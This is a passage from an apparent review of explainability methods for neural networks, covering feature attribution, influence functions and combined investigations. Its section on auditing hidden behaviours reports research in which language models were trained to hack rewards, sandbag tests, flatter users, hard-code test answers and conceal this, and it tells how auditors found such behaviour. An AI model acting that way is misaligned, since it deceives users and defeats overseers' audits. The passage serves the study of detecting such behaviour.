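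Even ProxySPEX needs many queries for long inputs. At the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, explaining the output for a 512-word review takes between about 9,000 and 37,000 queries. They used fairly small models that they could run themselves, but a single explanation would be expensive for a user who pays a company for each query.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) moves the querying to an earlier stage. It trains a separate network on prompts and responses from the closed model, then uses this stand-in to identify the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen part of a response. Explaining a new response is then quick and requires no queries to the closed model. However, the explanation describes the stand-in, and only further queries to the closed model could show whether both models depend on the same sentences.

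## Checking explanations obtained from queries

LIME and KernelSHAP give every feature a number even when a weighted sum approximates the network poorly or too few queries were sampled. Further queries can reveal some of these failures.

### Fit and sampling noise

A surrogate should predict the network's output on altered inputs that played no part in fitting it. The original queries can't test this. A linear model with 300 word coefficients can usually reproduce the scores of 200 altered texts exactly, whatever those scores are, because it has more coefficients than scores to match. The check is to alter the input afresh in the same way, query the network again and calculate

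$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the network's new scores and the other symbols are those of LIME. Suppose the weights are equal and the new scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A surrogate that misses each by 0.1 gets an $R^2$ of 0.875. One that misses each by 0.3 gets −0.125, so predicting the average every time would have been better. A good fit on the old queries with a poor fit on the new ones suggests that there were too few queries. If both fits are poor, a sum probably can't describe the network near this input, for example because features interact.

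Repeating the procedure with new random samples measures sampling noise, since the network and the input stay the same. In the earlier scan example, patch A has the higher Shapley value, but patch B contributes slightly more than A in one of the two orders. An estimate from a single random order therefore ranks B above A half the time. This falls to one time in eight with three orders and about one in a hundred with ten. If the ranking of two features keeps changing between repetitions even with many more queries, the results don't justify reporting one as more important than the other.

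### Stability for similar inputs

A related test compares the explanations of similar inputs. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on each of five tabular datasets and made slightly altered copies of each test input, discarding any copy that received a different label. They computed the Spearman correlation between the original's feature scores and each copy's, then averaged the correlations. They did this for LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internals by passing the difference between the output and a reference output back through the layers.

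| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Vascotto and colleagues multiply these correlations by 100 and label them percentages. SHAP's 13.50 on Adult therefore means an average correlation of 0.135, not agreement on 13.5 per cent of the features. Two unrelated rankings would have an average correlation of zero.

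The gap between DeepLIFT and the other two methods is large, but its cause is unclear. LIME and SHAP, unlike DeepLIFT, choose their queries at random, so part of the gap may be sampling noise. Running LIME and SHAP twice on the unaltered inputs would have shown how much. Rank correlation also weights unimportant features as heavily as important ones. If five features score 0.50, 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for one input, and 0.50, 0.30, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for its copy, the correlation is only 0.6, though no score changed by more than 0.02.

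High stability doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. A method that gave the same explanation for every input would get a perfect stability score of 1. A change in explanation between similar inputs isn't always an error either, because the network may treat those inputs differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, which is where the network is most likely to treat similar inputs differently. Vascotto and colleagues left out some of these cases by discarding copies that changed label.

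### Changing the neighbourhood and the baseline

A local explanation depends on how far the queries range from the input. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces an illustration in which linear approximations to one function at one point differ greatly because they cover different ranges. Suppose the network's score changes by $t^3 - t$ when a feature moves by $t$. The best straight line over the range from $-r$ to $r$ has a slope of $\tfrac{3}{5}r^2 - 1$. The slope is −0.85 for $r = 0.5$ and 1.4 for $r = 2$, so the feature appears to lower the score in one explanation and raise it in the other, although both lines are correct for their range. To check an explanation, one can repeat it with a narrower and a wider neighbourhood, and state the range if a sign or the top feature changes.

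The baseline, the set of inputs that stands in for missing features, needs the same treatment. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's income of 30 contributes −0.4 because the average is 40. If the baseline contains only rejected applicants, whose average income is 25, the same income contributes +0.2. Both numbers are correct, because this person earns less than the average applicant but more than the average rejected applicant. An explanation that gives the contribution without the comparison group is therefore incomplete.

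### Inputs that the network never saw

Some baselines create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a scan with half of its patches greyed out. The training loss measures errors only on real scans, so the network's output for such an input is a side effect of training and may be strange.

Imagine that a loan form records income twice, in fields $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the two always match. Three networks with the outputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ then treat every real applicant identically. For someone who earns 30 when the average is 40, Shapley values that replace each field independently come out like this:

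| Network | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | −20 | +10 | −10 |

The separate scores for the two income fields reflect how each network responds to forms where the fields differ, which nobody submits. Treating the two fields as one feature avoids the problem.

Researchers can also keep the altered inputs close to real ones. Vascotto and colleagues move each number about 5 per cent of the way towards a typical data point from a nearby group, and copy each category from that point with a probability of 5 per cent. If the typical point had an income of 50, an income of 30 would move to about 31. Copying only some categories may still produce a person who couldn't exist. For images, researchers can check an explanation by replacing the grey patches with blurred ones or with patches from other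 scans. If the ranking changes, the original explanation depended partly on the grey.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint that reports a machine-checked proof, argues that no ranking of collinear features (features that rise and fall together) can be faithful, stable and complete. The duplicated field illustrates why. Suppose training could just as easily have produced the network $x_1$ as the network $x_2$. A faithful ranking has to put a different field first for each network, so it can't stay the same across training runs unless it is incomplete and leaves the two fields unranked. This matters a lot to someone who wants to learn about the data, but someone explaining one finished network can give up stability across training runs, because only that network produced the output.

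### Deletion tests and disagreement between methods

In a deletion test, one removes features in order of their claimed importance and records the output after each removal, then does the same in random order. If removing an explanation's top five words lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, and removing five random words lowers it to 0.78 on average, the explanation fails the test.

A deletion test can also reject a good explanation if it removes too few features. Suppose the "tumour" score is 0.9 when either patch A or patch B is visible and 0.1 when neither is. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.4, but removing A alone changes nothing, and the score drops to 0.1 only when both are removed. The test also gives the model the same kind of unfamiliar input as the explanation did, and it favours methods that measure importance by deletion. Repeating it with a different replacement for the missing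 features guards against some of this.

Two methods can give contrasting explanations of the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Vascotto and colleagues take the term from work by Krishna and colleagues, first released in 2022. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites that work, among other evidence, for the claim that different methods tend to give widely different results. Vascotto and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to choose between methods without a known correct answer.

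Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they often measure different things. Occlusion and Shapley values gave patch A different scores in the scan example, and both were correct. Disagreement is a warning sign when the methods are supposed to measure the same thing, or when the user hasn't decided what to measure.

Vascotto and colleagues propose averaging explanations across a neural network, a random forest and a model that compares an input with its nearest neighbours. They acknowledge that averaging can make a feature the models disagree about look unimportant, since scores of 1, 1 and −2 average to zero. The average also doesn't explain any one of the three models, so it can't show why the network gave its output.

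None of these checks guarantees honesty, since a model's owner can manipulate explanations of this kind.

### Trials on models with known workings

The most demanding check is to explain a model that one already understands completely. LIME and SHAP do well on easy cases. Günther and colleagues note that both recover the coefficients of a linear function. Both methods begin to have difficulty when the model includes interactions between inputs.

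*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with a logical standard of importance. By this standard, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

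A model with two features is enough to make the standards conflict. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use this one and explain its output for the first row:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Setting feature 1 to 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are. Feature 1 therefore changes the average by +0.25 if it is revealed first and by −0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 changes the average by +0.5 if it is revealed first and by 0 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, higher than feature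 1's even though feature 2 is irrelevant.

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, each of which has 16 possible inputs. The right-hand column below shows their counts divided by the number of function-input pairs.

| Problem | Functions with the problem for at least one input | Share of all function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
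| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above all others | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The middle column looks alarming partly because a function counts if just one of its 16 inputs is bad. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, which trained networks may not resemble, and the calculation assumes that every input is equally likely. However, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports the problem in decision trees from practice, and Létoffé and colleagues give an example of it in a function whose output varies continuously with its inputs.

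Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure something other than relevance. In the two-feature model, feature 2 does affect the output whenever feature 1 is 0. Learning feature 2's value first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, which the Shapley value counts. Feature 1 scores zero because two effects cancel. On this view, the scores correctly divide the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75, while relevance depends on which features guarantee the output.

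The reply is mathematically sound, but it implies that the scores can mislead the people who use them. Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier advocates who promised that the scores would reflect any effect a feature might have. A doctor who sees a zero beside a symptom will probably conclude that the symptom didn't matter, which is wrong in cases like this one.

The critics themselves no longer blame the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the characteristic function, the rule $v(S)$ that assigns a value to each set of known features. Its replacement for the average output is

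$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this rule, the same Shapley formula gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. However, the scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. Strict guarantees are also hard to meet for an image network, because some bizarre arrangement of the remaining pixels might change almost any label. Nearly every pixel would then be relevant.

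Verifying a guarantee is also too slow for complex models, so Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, checks it only on a sample of inputs. If the sample consists of real applicants and no two have the same income, fixing an applicant's income will seem to guarantee the output because that applicant is the only one left to check.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on eleven datasets, giving both tools the same samples. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and concentrated on the top five features. The average was 0.84 for Iris and 0 for MNIST. They see essentially no correlation between the tools. That is too strong for Iris, although its lists were bound to overlap because the dataset has only four features. On MNIST, the top five features come from 784 pixels, and neighbouring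 pixels can be nearly interchangeable. The comparison shows that the choice of characteristic function can change the ranking completely, but not which ranking serves a user better.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a reader can infer from the scores about the network's behaviour near an input. For example, would raising this applicant's income raise the output? Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

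- **Completeness:** as with local accuracy, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients uses the model's internals, averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

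A case with one feature contains the main idea. An applicant earns 30, and the baseline consists of two people who earn 10 and 50. Three networks give these scores, with straight lines in between:

| Network | Income 10 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 | SHAP score of income at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

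With one feature, completeness means the SHAP score is the output at 30 minus the average of the outputs at 10 and 50. A small raise would help the applicant under P and hurt them under Q, yet both networks have a SHAP score of 0.10. Under R, a small raise has exactly the same effect as under P, but the score is negative. The score depends on the network's outputs for the two people in the baseline, and a flexible network can have any outputs there without changing its outputs around 30.

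The argument extends to many features because, for networks that ignore all features but one, linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. It requires that the baseline include inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible networks include ones with simple bends like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, for any rule that uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising network and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

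The theorem is a worst-case result covering every possible network, but training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they raised and lowered single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded the output. From these measurements they could determine directly whether raising a feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to infer the same facts from the attribution scores.

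SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, which makes sense because they measure how the model behaves near the input. On the image datasets, every method performed close to random guessing, but this is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the software scored pixels by masking them in groups, while the test changed one pixel at a time.

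All three SHAP scores in the table correctly compare the applicant with the baseline. The theorem shows that SHAP scores aren't enough to predict what a small change would do, though people often use them for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome.

Günther and colleagues make a broader claim, which also covers gradients, counterfactuals and anchors. They call an explanation informative if it shrinks the set of functions the network might be, measured by how well the remaining functions can fit random data. A gradient isn't informative about an arbitrary differentiable function, because a function with a slope of 2 at a point may still bend sharply right next to it. But if the slope is known to change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must stay between 1.9 and 2.1 within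 a distance of 0.1.

They conclude that current local explanations are meaningless without such extra knowledge. That goes too far for networks trained in practice, given how well gradients did on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular tasks. They also sensibly suggest that a developer could publish a limit on how fast the output can change, or verify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

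### Asking a narrower question

One can often find out what a particular change would do by making it and observing the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Given a limit on how fast the output can change, one can work out how many queries are enough.

Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and that raising the feature by up to 0.05 either changes the output by 0.01 or more at some point or never changes it. To find out which, we can divide the range into thirds and query the network at the middle of each. Every point in the range is then within about 0.0083 of a query, so if the output differs from the original by 0.01 anywhere, it differs by at least 0.0016 at the nearest query. Three queries, plus one for the original input, are therefore enough. If the output could change ten times as fast, we would need 26, plus the original.

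The number of queries needed grows quickly when features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect a sensitive network more than 90 per cent of the time. For most large networks, nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the output can change, so the queries could miss a narrow spike.

Many practical questions are narrower, such as whether the network relies on a hospital's watermark. A radiologist who suspects this can erase the watermark from a scan and query the network again. Doing this for 100 scans takes 200 queries and shows how many labels depend on the watermark. The altered scans are fairly realistic because they look like scans from a hospital that doesn't use a watermark.

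## Combining evidence from data, queries and internals

Erasing a watermark from scans can test whether a network associates it with tumours, but it doesn't show how the network learned that association, and someone has to suspect the watermark first. A ranking of influential training scans can raise that suspicion, but it doesn't show what in those scans mattered. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together when each narrows down what to look for in the other.

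### A procedure

Suppose a network labels a scan "tumour" and a radiologist doubts the label. An investigation could go like this:

1. **State a hypothesis and a rival.** The hypothesis might be that the network favours "tumour" over "healthy" because of hospital A's watermark. A rival is that hospital A's scanner produces dark images and the network responds to the darkness.
2. **Find the input features that matter.** Alter parts of the scan and record the gap between the two scores.
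3. **Find the training examples that matter.** Compute influence scores for the same gap, so that both steps explain the same number.
4. **Look for what these examples share.** Compare the top-ranked scans with equally many random ones. If 60 per cent of all training scans have the watermark, finding it on 60 per cent of the top-ranked ones means nothing.
5. **Inspect the internals where possible.** Check whether some component responds to the watermark. If a direction in the activations stands for it, Concept Influence can rank the training data by their effect on that direction.
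6. **Intervene.** Change the input, the training data or the component, and make a random change of the same size as a control.

The rival is there because some evidence fits both explanations:

| Evidence | If the network uses the watermark | If the network uses the darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked training scans | Mostly from hospital A | Mostly from hospital A, perhaps with dark scans from elsewhere |
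| Erasing the watermark from the scan | The gap shrinks | The gap hardly changes |
| Brightening the scan | The gap hardly changes | The gap shrinks |
| Training again with all watermarks erased | The gap shrinks | The gap hardly changes |

An investigator who stopped after the first row would probably feel confirmed in whichever explanation came to mind first.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

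Koh and Liang went through most of these steps in 2017 with a model that predicts whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 20,000 patients from more than 100 American hospitals, with 127 features each. Of the 24 children under ten, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set, and the task was to trace these errors back to the four children left in the training data.

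The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem. Fourteen other features had larger coefficients than the "child" indicator, which is 1 for children and 0 for everyone else. A coefficient describes how a feature affects the prediction, but it doesn't show when only a few patients determined the coefficient's value.

Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. Each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful.

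The inverse Hessian helps explain why the gap was so large. In a model like this one, only children contribute to the curvature for the "child" weight, and just 4 of the 20,000 patients were children. If the model is equally uncertain about both groups, the loss is about 2,500 times flatter in that direction than for an indicator that applies to half of the patients. Dividing by such a small curvature gives each child a large score. The other features in the sum dilute the effect, as would a penalty on large weights.

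A high score still doesn't show which of a child's 127 features mattered. For this, Koh and Liang considered what would happen if a patient stayed in the training data with different values. Changing the input of example $z$ by $\delta$ gives a new example $z_\delta$. Replacing one with the other takes the weight $1/n$ away from $z$ and gives it to $z_\delta$, so the basic influence formula predicts a change in test loss of

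$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathcal{I}_{\text{loss}}(z_\delta, z_{\text{test}}) - \mathcal{I}_{\text{loss}}(z, z_{\text{test}})\Big]$$

For a small change in a continuous feature, this becomes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\big]\, \delta$$

The matrix in brackets has one row per parameter and one column per feature. It describes how the training example's gradient changes when the example is edited. Multiplying it by the terms on its left gives one number for each feature of the training example. Most of the computation goes into the product of the test gradient and the inverse Hessian, which the ordinary scores already require.

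In a hypothetical example, a model has two yes-or-no features, "child" and "long stay". It gives children a 75 per cent chance of returning and everyone else 50 per cent, whatever the length of stay. The product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient is 8 for "child" and 0.5 for "long stay". A training child with a long stay who did return has a score of 0.25 × (8 + 0.5) = 2.125, where 0.25 is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Setting "long stay" to 0 lowers the score only to 0.25 × 8 = 2. Setting "child" to 0 instead lowers it to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so nearly all the harm came from that feature.

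This example uses the first formula. Koh and Liang point out that it also works for large changes, such as switching an indicator off. When they applied their feature-level formula to the four real children, the "child" indicator contributed a significant part of the influence.

The case was favourable to the method. The model was a logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions far better than a neural network does, and the problem lay in a single feature. Koh and Liang had also caused the errors themselves by deleting 20 children from the training data, so the deletion served as the intervention. Still, the influence scores identified the remaining children without anyone singling out age beforehand. Switching the indicator off in the test patients would have revealed the same dependence, but only to someone who already suspected it.

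### Salient words and influential examples

Three years later, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared evidence from the input with evidence from the training data for the same outputs. They fine-tuned the upper layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks: sentiment analysis (deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies another).

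The influence scores were checked by retraining the model without some of its training data. Removing the tenth of the data that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by an average of 6.0 per cent for sentiment analysis and 11.6 per cent for natural language inference. Removing a random tenth lowered confidence by 1.7 per cent for sentiment analysis and raised it by 0.1 per cent for natural language inference.

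Han and colleagues took their evidence from the input using a saliency map, which scores each word based on the gradient. They deleted one word from each test input, recomputed the influence scores and counted how many of the ten most influential examples stayed on the list. If the two methods agreed, deleting the word that most strongly supported the prediction should have changed the list most.

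| Deleted word | Sentiment: share that stayed | Inference: share that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median saliency | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Strongest opposition | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The methods agreed on sentiment but not on inference, where deleting the word that most opposed the prediction changed the list more.

One of the inference examples suggests why. The model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager." The training examples that most supported this answer were mostly pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, including one pair of identical sentences. The examples that most opposed it also shared many words but had the opposite label. The model may therefore have given the right answer just because the two sentences' words overlap. A saliency map can't show this because it scores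 each word separately, and overlap is a relation between the two sentences.

A query can test this hypothesis. "The manager encouraged the secretary" also shares nearly all its words with the first sentence, but the first sentence doesn't imply it. If the model predicts entailment here too, the overlap probably explains both answers. Han and colleagues used only 30 test inputs on the inference task, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain, but the limitation of word scores doesn't depend on the sample.

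### Which part of a training image mattered

Bacha and George (2025) applied a similar idea to images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, looking for the regions of training images that mattered for an output. They scored each training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test image's gradient. Then they computed how this score would change if they altered each pixel of the training image, and averaged the result over noisy copies to get a smoother map. They say that nobody had recognised the explanatory potential of Koh and Liang's pixel-level formula, but they overlook the hospital case.

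A model with two features illustrates what the method is meant to find. The correct rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example except (0, 2), which has the target 2. With a small penalty on the weights, the model predicts 2.4 for the test input (0, 3), where the correct value is 3. Data attribution assigns the entire 2.4 to the training example (0, 2), and the feature-level calculation assigns it to that example's second feature.

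To test the maps on a real network, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaced the others with the average colour and trained the network for one step on the result. Keeping the top 20 per cent of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20 per cent raised it by 0.083. When they kept 70 per cent, the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. The unmasked image lowered the loss by 0.218, more than any masked version, so the pixels outside the highlighted regions also helped. The network had not trained on the images used in the test, so the test measures what it would learn from a new image, which may differ from what it learned from earlier training images.

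The most useful result came from a planted shortcut. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep but not to the images of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and then often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one of these errors, they used Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method that highlights the regions of an input behind a label, and it highlighted mainly the sheep. The missing square caused the error, and no map of the test image can highlight something absent from that image. The top-ranked training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps of those images highlighted the square.

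Someone who saw a row of sheep with red squares would probably notice the squares without a map. Maps should matter more when the shortcut is subtle, such as a faint scanner artefact. Pasting the square into the test image would test the hypothesis directly.

Bacha and George chose gradient similarity partly because earlier tests had found that its top examples make sense to people, but those examples may not be the ones that affected the network most. When they used influence functions, outliers ranked high for many different test images, a problem Choe and colleagues also had.

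### Adding up data, parameters and training steps

Another approach is to account for every contribution in a single calculation. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) expresses a network's output as its output before training plus a sum of small contributions. Each contribution belongs to one training example, one parameter and one training step, with separate terms for weight decay.

Suppose a model outputs $w^2$ and a training step moves $w$ from 1 to 1.2, so the output rises from 1 to 1.44. The gradient at the start is 2, which gives a straight-line estimate of the rise of 2 × 0.2 = 0.40. The average gradient along the step is 2.2, which gives the exact rise, 2.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. If one training example pushed $w$ up by 0.3 and another pushed it down by 0.1, their contributions are 0.66 and −0.22. When calculated this way for every step and parameter, the contributions add up to the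 network's final output.

Summing the contributions over steps and parameters scores each training example, and summing them over examples and steps scores each parameter or layer. Eichin and colleagues checked the decomposition on three small networks. The decomposition reproduced all the networks' classifications when they averaged each gradient over 100 points along every training step. With 10 points, it reproduced only 74.8 per cent for a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They also pruned an image network by setting all but its highest-scoring weights to zero. The pruned network's accuracy was comparable to that of a network pruned by a standard method that retrains after every round of pruning.

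However, an exact sum does not predict the effect of removing an example. AdamW scales each step by past gradients, so removing an example changes how far the others move the parameters, and every later gradient is then computed at different parameter values. A run with 1,000 steps, a million parameters, 10,000 examples and ten outputs also has $10^{14}$ contributions for each input, so in practice one has to add them up in groups or skip steps.

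ExPLAIND doesn't cover the parts of the input. Eichin and colleagues mention DualXDA, which covers training data and input features but not parameters or training steps. In their position paper on unified attribution, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should study features, data and components together. They leave to future research the question of when the three kinds of attribution support or contradict one another.

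### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Auditing games test whether more kinds of evidence lead to better conclusions by giving investigators a model with a planted behaviour and asking them to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this, and three of four teams discovered the objective. In a game later that year, query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite both games but point out that human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to determine which kind of access made the difference.

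AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model that investigates on its own, so researchers can repeat the game many times. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

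| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with an assistant model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the assistant model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

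All but the last of these tools work through the model's text. Five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools made the results slightly worse on average.

Individual cases show how one kind of evidence can lead to another. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the models. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data had contained such users. This gave the investigator information about training data it could not access. It then compared how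 the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Internal evidence helped an investigator discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. Prompting tools worked even better, with success in up to 15 runs.

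More evidence can also make an investigation worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its effort on these false leads. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about code and didn't find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and expect it may narrow as investigators become more capable.

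These results concern finding a behaviour, not explaining where it came from, and none of the tools provided the training data or influence scores. Researchers also planted the behaviours by fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. AuditBench therefore gives no reason to abandon influence functions, but it is evidence against assuming that access to internals always improves an investigation.

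### A developer traces a real habit

Public investigations of behaviour that nobody planted are harder to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Unlike most faults, this one didn't show up as a drop in a test score or a jump in a training measurement.

Comparing outputs across personality settings narrowed the search for why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI found that it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature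 metaphors when training this personality. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings, and that OpenAI switched the personality off in March and removed the reward.

This investigation combined evidence from outputs and training, and ended with a change to the training. It traced the habit to a reward, which affects many examples at once, rather than to particular documents. Comparing outputs was not enough, because a third of the mentions occurred outside the Nerdy setting. Someone who relied on that comparison alone might have switched off the personality and left the habit in place everywhere else.

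Developers also use internal methods to assess their own models. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, Anthropic says it experimented with several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, when assessing the model's alignment.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a method identifies the watermark as the cause 80 per cent of the time when it is the cause, and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, one such result raises the probability that the watermark is the cause to 80 per cent. The same result from a second, equally accurate method with independent errors raises it to 94 per cent. If the second method fails in exactly the same cases as the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

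Methods for different kinds of attribution can share an approximation and its errors. Zhang and colleagues list linear approximations for inputs (LIME), training examples (Datamodels) and components (COAR). If two of these methods miss an interaction, their agreement isn't evidence that none exists. The maps of training images depend even more closely on the scores they refine, because each map is a derivative of the score. Errors in the score carry over to the map, so the map can't confirm the score.

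The way an investigator selects the data can also make influence functions and input attributions agree. If a search engine first picks documents that share words with the prompt, the most influential documents will contain the salient words whatever the model learned from them. Investigators add another shared error when they interpret the top-ranked documents and the high-scoring input features with the same hypothesis in mind. It helps to have someone describe what the documents have in common before they see which input features scored high.

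Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. Keenan and colleagues recommend using their loss-correlation test alongside activation-based detectors because attackers can disguise a network's activations. Editing the input or retraining on changed data doesn't depend on gradient-based scores, so these interventions are usually the best independent check.

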